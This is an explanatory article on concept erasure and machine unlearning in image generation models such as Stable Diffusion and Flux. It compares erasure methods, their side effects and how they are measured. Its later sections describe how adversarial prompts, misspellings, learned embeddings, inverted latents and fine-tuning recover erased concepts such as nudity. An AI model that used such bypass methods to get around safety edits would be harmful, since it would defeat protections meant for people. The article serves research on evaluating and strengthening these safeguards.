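# Whether machine unlearning can stop generative models producing a concept, and how robust the removal is

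## What it means to remove a concept from a generative model

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model to remove an ability or the influence of some of its training data, without retraining the model from scratch. The field grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and researchers wanted to know how a company could do this after a model had learned from the data. Developers of generative models, which produce new images or text, now also want to stop a model from producing a whole concept. A concept can be anything a model can depict or describe, such as nudity, a cartoon character, a painter's style or the biology of dangerous viruses. For image models, researchers call this concept erasure. Lawmakers have begun to want something similar, most recently in the European Union's ban on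 AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Whether unlearning can remove a concept depends partly on how these models work and partly on what "removed" means.

### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into an image

Much of the research on concept erasure uses Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, meaning that anyone can download, run and change its parameters. It is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design.

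Training works backwards from finished pictures. An encoder compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. The training program adds random noise to the latent, at a strength it picks at random, and a neural network tries to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the image's caption. The network's parameters then shift so as to shrink the error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

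where $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $z_t$ the latent at noise level $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau_\theta$ the text encoder that turns the caption into numbers, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. To make a new image, the program begins with pure noise, asks the network for a prediction, takes away part of the predicted noise, and repeats. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

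In Stable Diffusion the text encoder is CLIP, which other researchers had already trained to match images with captions. It has 123 million parameters, against about 860 million in the noise-predicting network (a U-Net), according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Cross-attention connects the two. Each location in the image produces a query, and each piece of the prompt produces a key and a value. The more closely a query matches a key, the more the corresponding value contributes to that location. Later models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), and some use a far larger text encoder. They still use one part to read the prompt and another to make the picture, so an edit can break the link between the word "nude" and a nude body while leaving the rest of the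 network able to draw one.

The last ingredient is guidance. A network that merely takes the prompt as one more input tends to follow it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, fixed this by blanking out the label or caption at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At every step of generation the program computes both predictions and combines them:

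$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the encoded prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, with $w = s-1$.) At a scale of 0 the prompt has no effect, and at a scale of 1 the result is the plain prompted prediction. Scales above 1 exaggerate whatever the prompt changed, so images match the prompt better but vary less. For example, if the network predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. The term in brackets isolates what the prompt contributes. If the prompt names a concept, subtracting this term instead of adding it moves generation away from that concept.

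### Why a concept does not fit the original definition of unlearning

The original definition of unlearning, from *Making AI Forget You* by Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), concerned deleting one person's record from a trained model, not removing a concept. They observed that for many standard models, the only complete way to do this is to train a new model on the remaining data, which often takes too much computation. Their criterion for a more efficient method, as *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) restates it, is that its results must follow exactly the same probability distribution as the results of retraining without the record. The criterion compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. For k-means, a simple method for sorting data into clusters, Ginart and colleagues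 found deletion methods that were on average more than 100 times as efficient as retraining.

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, adopted a looser version that also came out of the 2019 work. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the part to forget, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The method passes if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

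and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero the match is exact, and when they are small nobody can reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. For large networks this is a very high bar. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods which are cheap to compute and adjust the existing model locally cannot feasibly reach it, because their results depend on the model's training history.

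A model that behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data might still produce the concept. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that recognises shapes. The forget set holds two circles and one star. The remaining training data has many circles but few stars, so a model retrained without the forget set still recognises the two circles and fails only on the star. The paper calls removing only the forget set's influence "untraining". The right comparison for removing the concept of a circle is a model that never saw any circle, and making that comparison requires the full set of training examples that contain circles.

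Triantafillou and colleagues concede that it may be impossible in practice to list that full set, and that a partial set does not determine which concept it represents. Ten oil paintings of nude women, for example, could represent nudity, women or oil painting. Their definition excludes abilities so general that no natural subset of the data corresponds to them, such as detecting edges in a picture.

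The fullest treatment of the problem is *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by more than thirty computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers. Its running example is Spiderman. A developer could find and delete every copyrighted picture of the character and retrain the model, but the training data would still include photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might work, but it would ruin the model for much else. The paper also describes a real case, CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World. When a user types "Mickey Mouse",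 the model can draw something that closely resembles him.

So even retraining, which the technical literature calls the gold standard, can fail to stop a model producing a concept. A model can also combine what remains to work out what was removed. Bogen and colleagues point out that the contents of a high school chemistry course are enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would delete that material. Finally, users can put missing information in the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as if it had never been removed.

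### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that researchers had been treating as one. Removal takes the influence of particular training data out of the model's parameters, while suppression keeps certain content out of what users see. Suppression includes filters that check prompts or outputs. It also includes most methods that alter the model itself, because these make the unwanted output less likely but don't guarantee that the model could never produce it. By this classification, nearly everything called unlearning in generative AI is suppression.

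Their "removal" concerns data, but for a concept it is more useful to ask what the model is able to produce. Removal leaves the model unable to produce the concept, whereas suppression keeps the concept out of the outputs but may leave the ability in the model. CommonCanvas shows why data and ability need to be considered separately, because the model gained the ability even though its makers excluded the data from the beginning.

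Neither goal exactly matches what laws require. If a statute requires deleting someone's data from a training set, suppressing outputs about that person will probably not comply. But in a 2019 ruling on Google's search results, Europe's highest court accepted hiding links from searchers within the Union and did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying information. Copyright depends on whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work, which courts have never reduced to a formula a program could apply. A filter that blocks Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system still holds the information even if the model has lost it. For weapons, the danger depends on what users already know and what they do with an answer, which no change to the model can control. Bogen and colleagues therefore advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made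 reasonable best efforts and to expect imperfect results.

This argument from principle establishes that no current method can guarantee a concept will never appear, but only experiments can show how often it will. The frequency matters because a regulator might treat one image in ten million very differently from one in ten. The paper's further claim, that technical solutions are unlikely to improve much any time soon, is a forecast. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) published a shorter version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, with the same title and a different author order.

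*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, argues that privacy law and newer AI laws create a growing need for unlearning, and treats the technique as a fairly direct answer to them. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that unlearning works. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would keep the term "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely defined set of data and describe everything else as suppression, editing or refusal. (Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, reserving "unlearning" for concepts and "untraining" for data, so the vocabulary is unlikely to settle soon.) Yoon and colleagues also consider an objection that is important for bans on output: if the harm lies in what users can get out of a model, it is enough that the model doesn't produce it. They agree that this is often enough when control of outputs is the only goal,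 but not when the restriction has to survive later changes to the model. Anyone who holds an open-weight model can make such changes at will, while users of a hosted service reach the model only through the provider's servers and have far fewer ways to alter it.

The wording of official reports has shifted too. An interim scientific report for the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, quoted by Bogen and colleagues, said that unlearning could help to "remove" undesirable capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes algorithms that "suppress" abilities such as generating photorealistic nude images. It adds that it has so far proved hard to build open-weight models that robustly resist harmful further training.

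### Four tests of whether a concept is gone

Suppressing a concept and removing it can look the same from a model's outputs, so what a result shows depends on the test used. Researchers use four broad kinds of test, each giving the tester more control over the model than the last.

In the mildest test, the tester asks for the concept in plain words and counts how often it appears. Yoon and colleagues find that evaluations of language models rely heavily on such checks, which treat something as "forgotten" if the model no longer gives the expected answer. A model that refuses every question on the subject would get a perfect score.

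Adversarial prompts are inputs chosen to make a model produce what its safeguards should stop. Yoon and colleagues report that rewording a question, translating it or adding a cover story is often enough to make a language model produce supposedly forgotten content. With image models, an attacker can also use a program to search for odd strings of text that produce the concept without naming it. If such an attack works, the model almost certainly still had the ability to produce the concept, unless the prompt itself supplied what was missing.

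A tester with access to a model's internals can look for the concept in the network's intermediate activity rather than rely on prompts. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, did this for 12 unlearning methods. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the features of the class each method had supposedly unlearned. They then used those features to steer the model's activity as it ran. For most of the methods, the model recovered the forgotten class at a high rate, which means the information had remained in the middle layers and only the final decision had changed. Tests of outputs alone had not revealed this. The models classify images rather than generate them, so the result suggests that concept erasure in generative models may have the same weakness but doesn't measure how often it does.

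Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of new data, is the hardest of the four to withstand. If a little fine-tuning brings the concept back, the earlier change probably left most of the ability in place. Sometimes the new data need not concern the concept. Bogen and colleagues cite work in which training on unrelated, harmless material restored a language model's answers about biological hazards. But any capable model can learn to draw nudes from enough pictures of them, even if it never could before, so recovery alone proves little. Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing the result with a reference model trained without the data in question. If the erased model recovers the concept much faster than the reference model learns it, the removal was incomplete.

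Ordinary users of a hosted service can generally apply only the first two tests, while anyone can apply all four to an open-weight model.

### What the usual measurements miss

Studies of erasure mostly report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that still produce the erased concept:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts in which the detector finds the concept}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

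The detector is normally another AI model, such as a classifier that labels exposed body parts, and its mistakes affect the measured rate. The rate will be too low if the detector misses nudity in drawings, and too high if it flags swimwear. The rate also covers only the attacks that someone tried, so a better attack could succeed more often even if the measured rate is low.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. If each attempt to make a model produce the concept has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts will succeed at least once about 40% of the time, and a hundred almost always will. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past the safeguards of AI systems about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, a success rate of less than 7% each would produce that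 result. Two studies can therefore report very different rates for the same model if one measures the share of images that show the concept and the other measures the share of prompts that produce at least one such image.

Other measurements track what erasure does to the rest of the model's output. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. A standard image classifier converts every image into a list of features, and the score measures how far apart the two batches lie:

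$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. Lower is better. FID takes no account of the prompt, so a model that draws lovely dogs when someone asks for cats can still score well. It also inherits the classifier's blind spots. Ho and Salimans raised the possibility that an earlier form of guidance, which relied on a classifier's gradients, improved such scores partly by fooling classifiers. Because guidance itself shifts FID, a comparison between an erased model and the original is fair only when both use the same scale.

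The CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts. CLIP converts the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, averaged over many images, so higher is better. The score is a poor measure of realism. It is also partly circular for Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder, so it may miss errors in encoding the prompt that the two share.

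Both scores are averages, usually over thousands of everyday captions, but erasure tends to damage concepts close to the target. A model with nudity erased might also draw bare arms, swimmers or classical sculpture badly while its averages hardly change. Triantafillou and colleagues point to evidence that erasing one concept can degrade others entangled with it. To catch this, a tester has to write separate prompts for the neighbouring concepts and check each one.

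## Erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion by changing its weights

Most research on concept erasure has tried to stop Stable Diffusion from producing images of naked people. The first version of the model, released in 2022, came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone running the code could switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours. This only partly worked. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a benchmark that covers violence, self-harm and sexual content. NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

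Their alternative, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from the finished model and changes its weights. It needs only the name of the concept.

### Training the model away from a word

ESD aims for a model that produces each image less often the more the image looks like the concept. If $\theta^*$ stands for the original model's weights, $\theta$ for the edited model's and $c$ for the concept, the goal is

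$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the image removes $P(c)$, which doesn't depend on the image, and leaves

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

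In a diffusion model, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image is proportional to the predicted noise, with a minus sign. The same factor multiplies every term, so noise predictions can take the place of the gradients. The edited model should therefore satisfy

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\right]$$

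The right-hand side is the guidance formula from the previous section with a scale of $-\eta$. If one number in the original network's prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 with the prompt "nudity", then at $\eta = 1$ the edited network should predict 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 when given "nudity". Ordinary guidance then widens the gap between the two networks, so the word pushes the image further away from what it used to produce. At a scale of 7.5, the original model would use 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, while the edited one would use 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.1 = −0.55 if training hasn't changed its unprompted prediction.

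Training needs no outside pictures, because the model generates its own. The program keeps one frozen copy of the model and edits another. At each step, the edited copy partly denoises an image from the prompt "nudity", and the frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program combines the two predictions into a target, then adjusts the edited copy's weights to bring its own prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps, using one image in each.

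The effect of erasure depends on which weights the method changes. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the image network, the U-Net. It suits a painter's style, which should disappear when a prompt names the painter, but other artists' styles should not. ESD-u changes the rest of the U-Net instead. Gandikota and colleagues used it for nudity because a prompt can produce a nude image without mentioning nudity.

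On the I2P prompts, ESD-u cut the number of flagged images from 796 to 134, a fall of 83%. The model retrained on filtered data produced 417. Raising $\eta$ erased more nudity but made the model worse at drawing other things. Gandikota and colleagues measured this by having their nudity-erased models draw ten kinds of everyday object and checking whether an image classifier could still recognise them. At $\eta = 1$, the model erased 83% of nudity and the classifier's accuracy fell by 7%. At $\eta = 3$, it erased 88% and accuracy fell by 14%. At $\eta = 10$, it erased 92% and accuracy fell by 34%, about five times the fall at $\eta = 1$.

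The researchers also erased ten objects, using a separate model for each. On average, an image classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Some erasures were superficial. With "church" erased, the model left out the crosses but often still drew the building, and the classifier labeled 54.2% of the images as churches.

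Since the paper was published, researchers have brought erased concepts back with adversarial prompts and with fine-tuning. The paper's abstract says that users cannot circumvent the erasure even if they have the weights. These users have no separate filter to delete, but the paper's experiments used ordinary prompts.

### Rewriting how the model reads a word

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that edits the model without training. It changes the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a piece of the prompt into a key and a value. For each matrix, UCE calculates a replacement, $W$, that processes the erased words as if they were other words. The edit takes less than a minute.

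Let $c_i$ be the text embeddings (lists of numbers from the text encoder) of the concepts to erase, $v_i^*$ the outputs they should give instead, and $c_j$ the embeddings of concepts to preserve. With a small penalty $\lambda$ for moving the weights, the new matrix minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

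Everything here is a square, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_j W_{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T + \lambda W_{\text{old}}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^T + \sum_j c_j c_j^T + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

*Empty SPACE* (2026), a later refinement of UCE, points out that the penalty also guarantees that the second bracket has an inverse. The replacement output for an artist's style comes from a general word such as "art", and the one for nudity comes from an empty prompt.

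An invented three-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, "nudity" has the embedding (1, 0, 0), and "clothed person" has (0, 1, 0). The edit should erase "nudity" and preserve "clothed person", which also serves as the replacement instead of the empty prompt. A third embedding, (0, 0, 1), is on neither the erase list nor the preserve list. It might represent the name of a painter known for nudes. The first number in each output is the strength of the signal to draw a naked body. The old matrix gives the painter's name an output of (0.8, 0, 0.6) because the model has learned what he painted.

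The three embeddings are at right angles, so the formula handles each one separately. For "nudity" the new output is the replacement plus 0.1 times the old output, all divided by 1.1:

$$\frac{(0, 1, 0) + 0.1 \times (1, 0, 0)}{1.1} \approx (0.09,\ 0.91,\ 0)$$

For the painter's name, no term in either sum applies. Only the penalty is left, and it cancels:

$$\frac{0.1 \times (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)}{0.1} = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$$

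| Direction | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| "nudity" (erased) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.09, 0.91, 0) |
| "clothed person" (preserved) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| painter's name (unlisted) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |

The word "nudity" has lost 91% of its effect, but the painter's name still pushes the model toward a naked body exactly as strongly as before. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because $\lambda$ cancels out at any value above zero.

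Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and are rarely at right angles, so editing the output for one phrase also changes the output for others. For example, if an unlisted phrase has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), which partly overlaps with "nudity", its output changes 0.6 times as much as the output for "nudity" does. This is welcome, though incomplete, if the phrase is "without clothes", but it damages something harmless if the phrase is "swimmer". The edit treats a synonym and a harmless related phrase the same way unless someone has put one of them on a list.

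When Gandikota and colleagues repeated the object test with UCE, accuracy on the erased object fell to 2.6%, and accuracy on the other objects did not drop. On the I2P prompts, UCE reduced nudity detections by only 49%, probably because many of those prompts never mention nudity, while the object test's prompts name the object.

On the same nudity test, Gandikota and colleagues report a 64% reduction for ESD-u, whereas the ESD paper reported 83%. Both papers used the same prompts and detector, and they shared several researchers. Details such as the detector's threshold may explain the gap, but its size is a reason not to read much into small differences between methods.

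UCE can make many edits at once, but too many degrade the model. After UCE erased 100 artists, the model's scores on everyday captions stayed close to the original's. After it erased 500, the model's FID worsened from 14.49 to 72.40.

### What later methods add

The text encoder processes the prompt as a whole, so in "a photo of a puppy" the embeddings of the other words also carry some information about the puppy. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. An edit to the named word alone can therefore miss information about the concept in the rest of the prompt.

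MACE therefore begins with a closed-form edit like UCE's, but applies it to the neighbouring words. To erase "airplane", it changes the weights so that the other words in the prompt produce the keys and values they would if "sky" replaced "airplane". Next it trains a small add-on to the weights (a LoRA) for each concept. The original model generates eight pictures of the concept, another program marks where the concept appears in them, and training reduces attention from those areas to the concept's name. A final closed-form step merges the LoRAs into one set of weights.

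The training focuses on the later denoising steps because the early steps set the rough layout, which is similar for any portrait. Changing the early steps to erase the actor Paul Walker would therefore also affect other people called Paul. Lu and colleagues report erasing up to 100 concepts in this way.

Other researchers have tried to expand the list of directions. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, have a language model write many descriptions of a concept, then train on random blends of the descriptions' embeddings. They also use reference pictures, and they test whether a model that has lost "gun" can still draw a camera, which has a similar shape. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a closed-form edit based on the cross-attention layers' activity during image generation. Differently worded prompts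 may produce similar activity, so the edit could reach phrasings that nobody listed. Other methods train the model against adversarial prompts during erasure. All of these cover more directions than a single word does, but they still depend on samples of a concept, which can miss parts of it.

### Damage to the rest of the model

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had erased nudity. They measured erasure on 200 I2P prompts for which the original model always produced nudity. Then they had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt without the nudity, turning "a naked man" into "a man", and used an automatic question-answering score to check whether the pictures matched the new prompts. They also ran T2I-CompBench++, a test of composition with prompts like "a green banana and a brown dog", which require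 the model to put the right colours on the right things. The table shows some of the methods.

| Method | Prompts without nudity | Match to rewritten prompts | Composition | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | – | – | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59% | −2.9% | +0.4% | 18.04 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −36.6% | −16.6% | 18.82 |
| ESD | 93% | −9.2% | −10.5% | 17.96 |
| UCE | 93.5% | −1.8% | +1.2% | 18.24 |
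| ACE | 99.5% | −14.7% | 0.0% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −11.4% | −2.8% | 18.49 |
| ADV | 100% | −64.5% | −36.6% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −74.4% | −48.2% | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −92.7% | −83.7% | 73.11 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and composition. The bottom rows support this: EraseDiff has largely stopped working as an image model, and SalUn tends to produce repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. But ACE and ResAlign-u erased nudity almost completely with little or no average loss in composition, so the trade-off is only a tendency. Both did get noticeably worse at the rewritten prompts, which are the harmless prompts closest to the erased ones.

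UCE's composition score rose slightly, but on GenEval, a second test, its success at drawing two requested objects together fell by 24%. ADV, which uses adversarial training, has almost the same FID as UCE even though its composition score fell by more than a third.

UCE's 93.5% here is also much higher than the 49% in its own paper, but the two figures measure different things. The 93.5% is the share of 200 selected prompts that no longer produce nudity, and the 49% is the fall in nudity detections over the whole benchmark.

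Damage to similar concepts is clearest with flowers and dogs, for which datasets already name dozens of similar classes. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased one breed or flower from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had a classifier identify images of the others. After they erased the bluetick hound, accuracy on other breeds fell to 57% of the original model's with UCE, 48% with ESD-u and 46% with MACE. After they erased a flower called alpine sea holly, accuracy on other flowers fell to between 58% and 66% of the original model's with the same three methods.

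Erasing ten breeds at once was far worse, with UCE keeping 10% of the other breeds and MACE less than 2%, although MACE is designed to erase many concepts together. Ten dog breeds probably overlap much more than the concepts in MACE's own tests. Shi and colleagues were also promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the older ones as carefully as their inventors would. The rival method reinforces neighbouring concepts while it suppresses the target. It kept 92% of the other breeds, but the classifier still recognised the erased breeds 27% of the time. It also acts while the model is making an image, so a person running the model could leave it out.

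### Flux and other newer models

Newer image models differ from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ways that affect all of these methods. Flux, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, has no separate cross-attention layers. Pieces of the prompt and the image go through the same attention layers together, so the text does not have to pass through a matrix of its own. Flux also predicts a velocity, the direction from noise towards the finished image, whereas older models predict noise.

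Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, describe a further obstacle in Flux's text encoder, T5, which handles whole sentences well but represents single words oddly. The words they found closest to "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl", so a method that relies on the encoder to find synonyms would get the wrong words. They also tried blocking the image's attention to the forbidden word. This worked when the word was spelled correctly, but with "Nike" blocked, the misspelling "Nikke" still produced the brand.

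ESD's formula carries over, with velocity in place of noise. EraseAnything, the method that Fan and colleagues extend, trains a LoRA towards this target and adds a penalty on attention to the concept's name. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes the training as alternating between this erasing goal and a second one that protects unrelated concepts. In Fan and colleagues' newer version, if an erasing step would damage the protected concepts by more than a set tolerance, the program adjusts the step to reduce the conflict between the two goals.

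*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLOCK, a method for Flux and its contemporaries, which have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network. BLOCK replaces this layer with a copy that splits the text signal into separate features, then changes the features for the concept so that they give the output of an empty prompt. Kumar and colleagues call the change permanent even for someone who holds the weights, because removing the new layer would break the model, but a user could put the old layer back because the original Flux is public.

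Both papers report nudity detections for Flux on the 4,703 I2P prompts:

| Method on Flux | All detections | Fall | Female breasts or genitals | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 605 | – | 161 | 21.32 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 16% | 145 | 23.08 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 48% | 77 | 22.48 |
| MACE | 256 | 58% | 55 | 24.15 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 67% | 48 | 21.75 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 70% | 33 | 21.67 |
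| UCE | 173 | 71% | 39 | 30.71 |
| BLOCK | 153 | 75% | 35 | 22.78 |

The older methods still work on Flux, but less well. ESD-u removes about half of the detections, compared with 83% in its original test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE removes more, but makes the pictures visibly worse. *GEM* (2026) notes that the right settings for Flux are less well established, so poor settings may explain some of ESD's weakness. The study left out some popular methods because they, or their published code, did not work on Flux or Stable Diffusion 3.

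The first column is an odd measure of nudity, because 377 of the original model's 605 detections are armpits, bellies and feet. When only female breasts and genitals are counted, EraseAnything++ does slightly better than BLOCK and UCE. By either count, the best methods leave between a fifth and a third of the detections, even though the prompts were not optimised to defeat them.

The ranking of methods also depends on who runs the test. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) introduces a method that needs no training. It corrects the velocity during generation, but only when the velocity points towards the erased concept, according to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026). In *Differential Vector Erasure*'s tests on Flux, which erased bananas, Siamese cats and geese together, a classifier still recognised the erased objects in 35% of EraseAnything's images and 68% of ESD's, but in none of the new method's.

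Erasure is harder in video because a concept that is absent from the opening frames can appear later. Fan and colleagues tested EraseAnything++ on Open-Sora, an open video model. On one set of prompts describing nudity, it reduced the share of frames with nudity from 59% to 17%. Nudity appeared later in 7% of the videos that began without it.

Much of the evidence still concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4. Studies by Komaei Koma and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues both used it in 2026, four years after its release, and Kumar and colleagues observe that most evaluations of trained erasure methods still focus on models with a U-Net. Tools for measuring erasure can also fail on newer models. Kumar and colleagues applied a standard benchmark's style classifier, trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, to unedited images from four newer models, and it recognised the right style about 6% of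 the time at best. An erasure method that changed nothing in those models would therefore have scored at least 94% with that classifier.

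## Testing erased models with adversarial prompts

Most of the rates in the previous section came from prompts that nobody had optimised to defeat the erasure, but a program can search for inputs that bring the concept back. ESD cut nudity detections by 83% in its inventors' own test, but an automated attack called UnlearnDiffAtk still makes models erased with ESD produce nudity 73% of the time (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*). Reported rates for newer defences are below 10%, and zero in some tests.

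### Text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of input in *M-ErasureBench*. A text prompt is made of words, or of odd strings that a program has found. A learned embedding is a list of numbers, fitted to pictures of the concept, that takes the place of a word. An inverted latent is the starting noise from which a diffusion model would rebuild a particular picture. Ordinary users also use learned embeddings to teach a model about their own dog, and inverted latents to edit a photograph.

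The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, rather than nudity. An object detector judged whether the erased class appeared in each image. The three erasure methods were ESD, UCE and Receler, the last of which trains against adversarial prompts. "With access" means the attacker prepared the embedding or latent on the erased model itself. "Without access" means the attacker prepared it on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is public, and then used it on the erased model.

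| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial text prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, with access | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding, without access | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, with access | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, without access | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

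The original model drew the class 96.1% of the time from a plain prompt, so all three methods suppress much of that output when nobody attacks them. Receler's training also protected against adversarial text. It helped much less against embeddings fitted to the erased model, and not at all against inverted latents prepared with access. In a harder version of the test without access, learned embeddings succeeded 74.0% of the time against ESD and 54.2% against UCE, while their success rate against Receler hardly changed.

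Inverted latents are weaker evidence than learned embeddings that a model can still produce an erased concept. The attacker starts from a picture that already shows an airplane, and with an empty prompt the model mostly rebuilds that picture. A model that had never learned to draw airplanes might partly rebuild it too, but the benchmark includes no such model for comparison. With learned embeddings, the model has to compose a new image from random noise.

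Weng and colleagues also propose a remedy, IRECE. Partway through generation, it locates the area of the image where the concept is forming and replaces that area with fresh noise. Against inverted latents with access, this lowered the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE. IRECE runs alongside the model, so anyone who has the weights could leave it out.

### Training against the attacker

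The older defense against these attacks is to include them in the erasure training. Zhang and colleagues introduced AdvUnlearn, which repeatedly uses an attack to find a prompt that restores the concept, then applies ESD's training to erase that prompt as well. Their first attempt, which simply combined these two steps, lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 73.24% to 43.48%, but it raised the FID from 18.18 to 26.48 and made images of ordinary scenes visibly worse.

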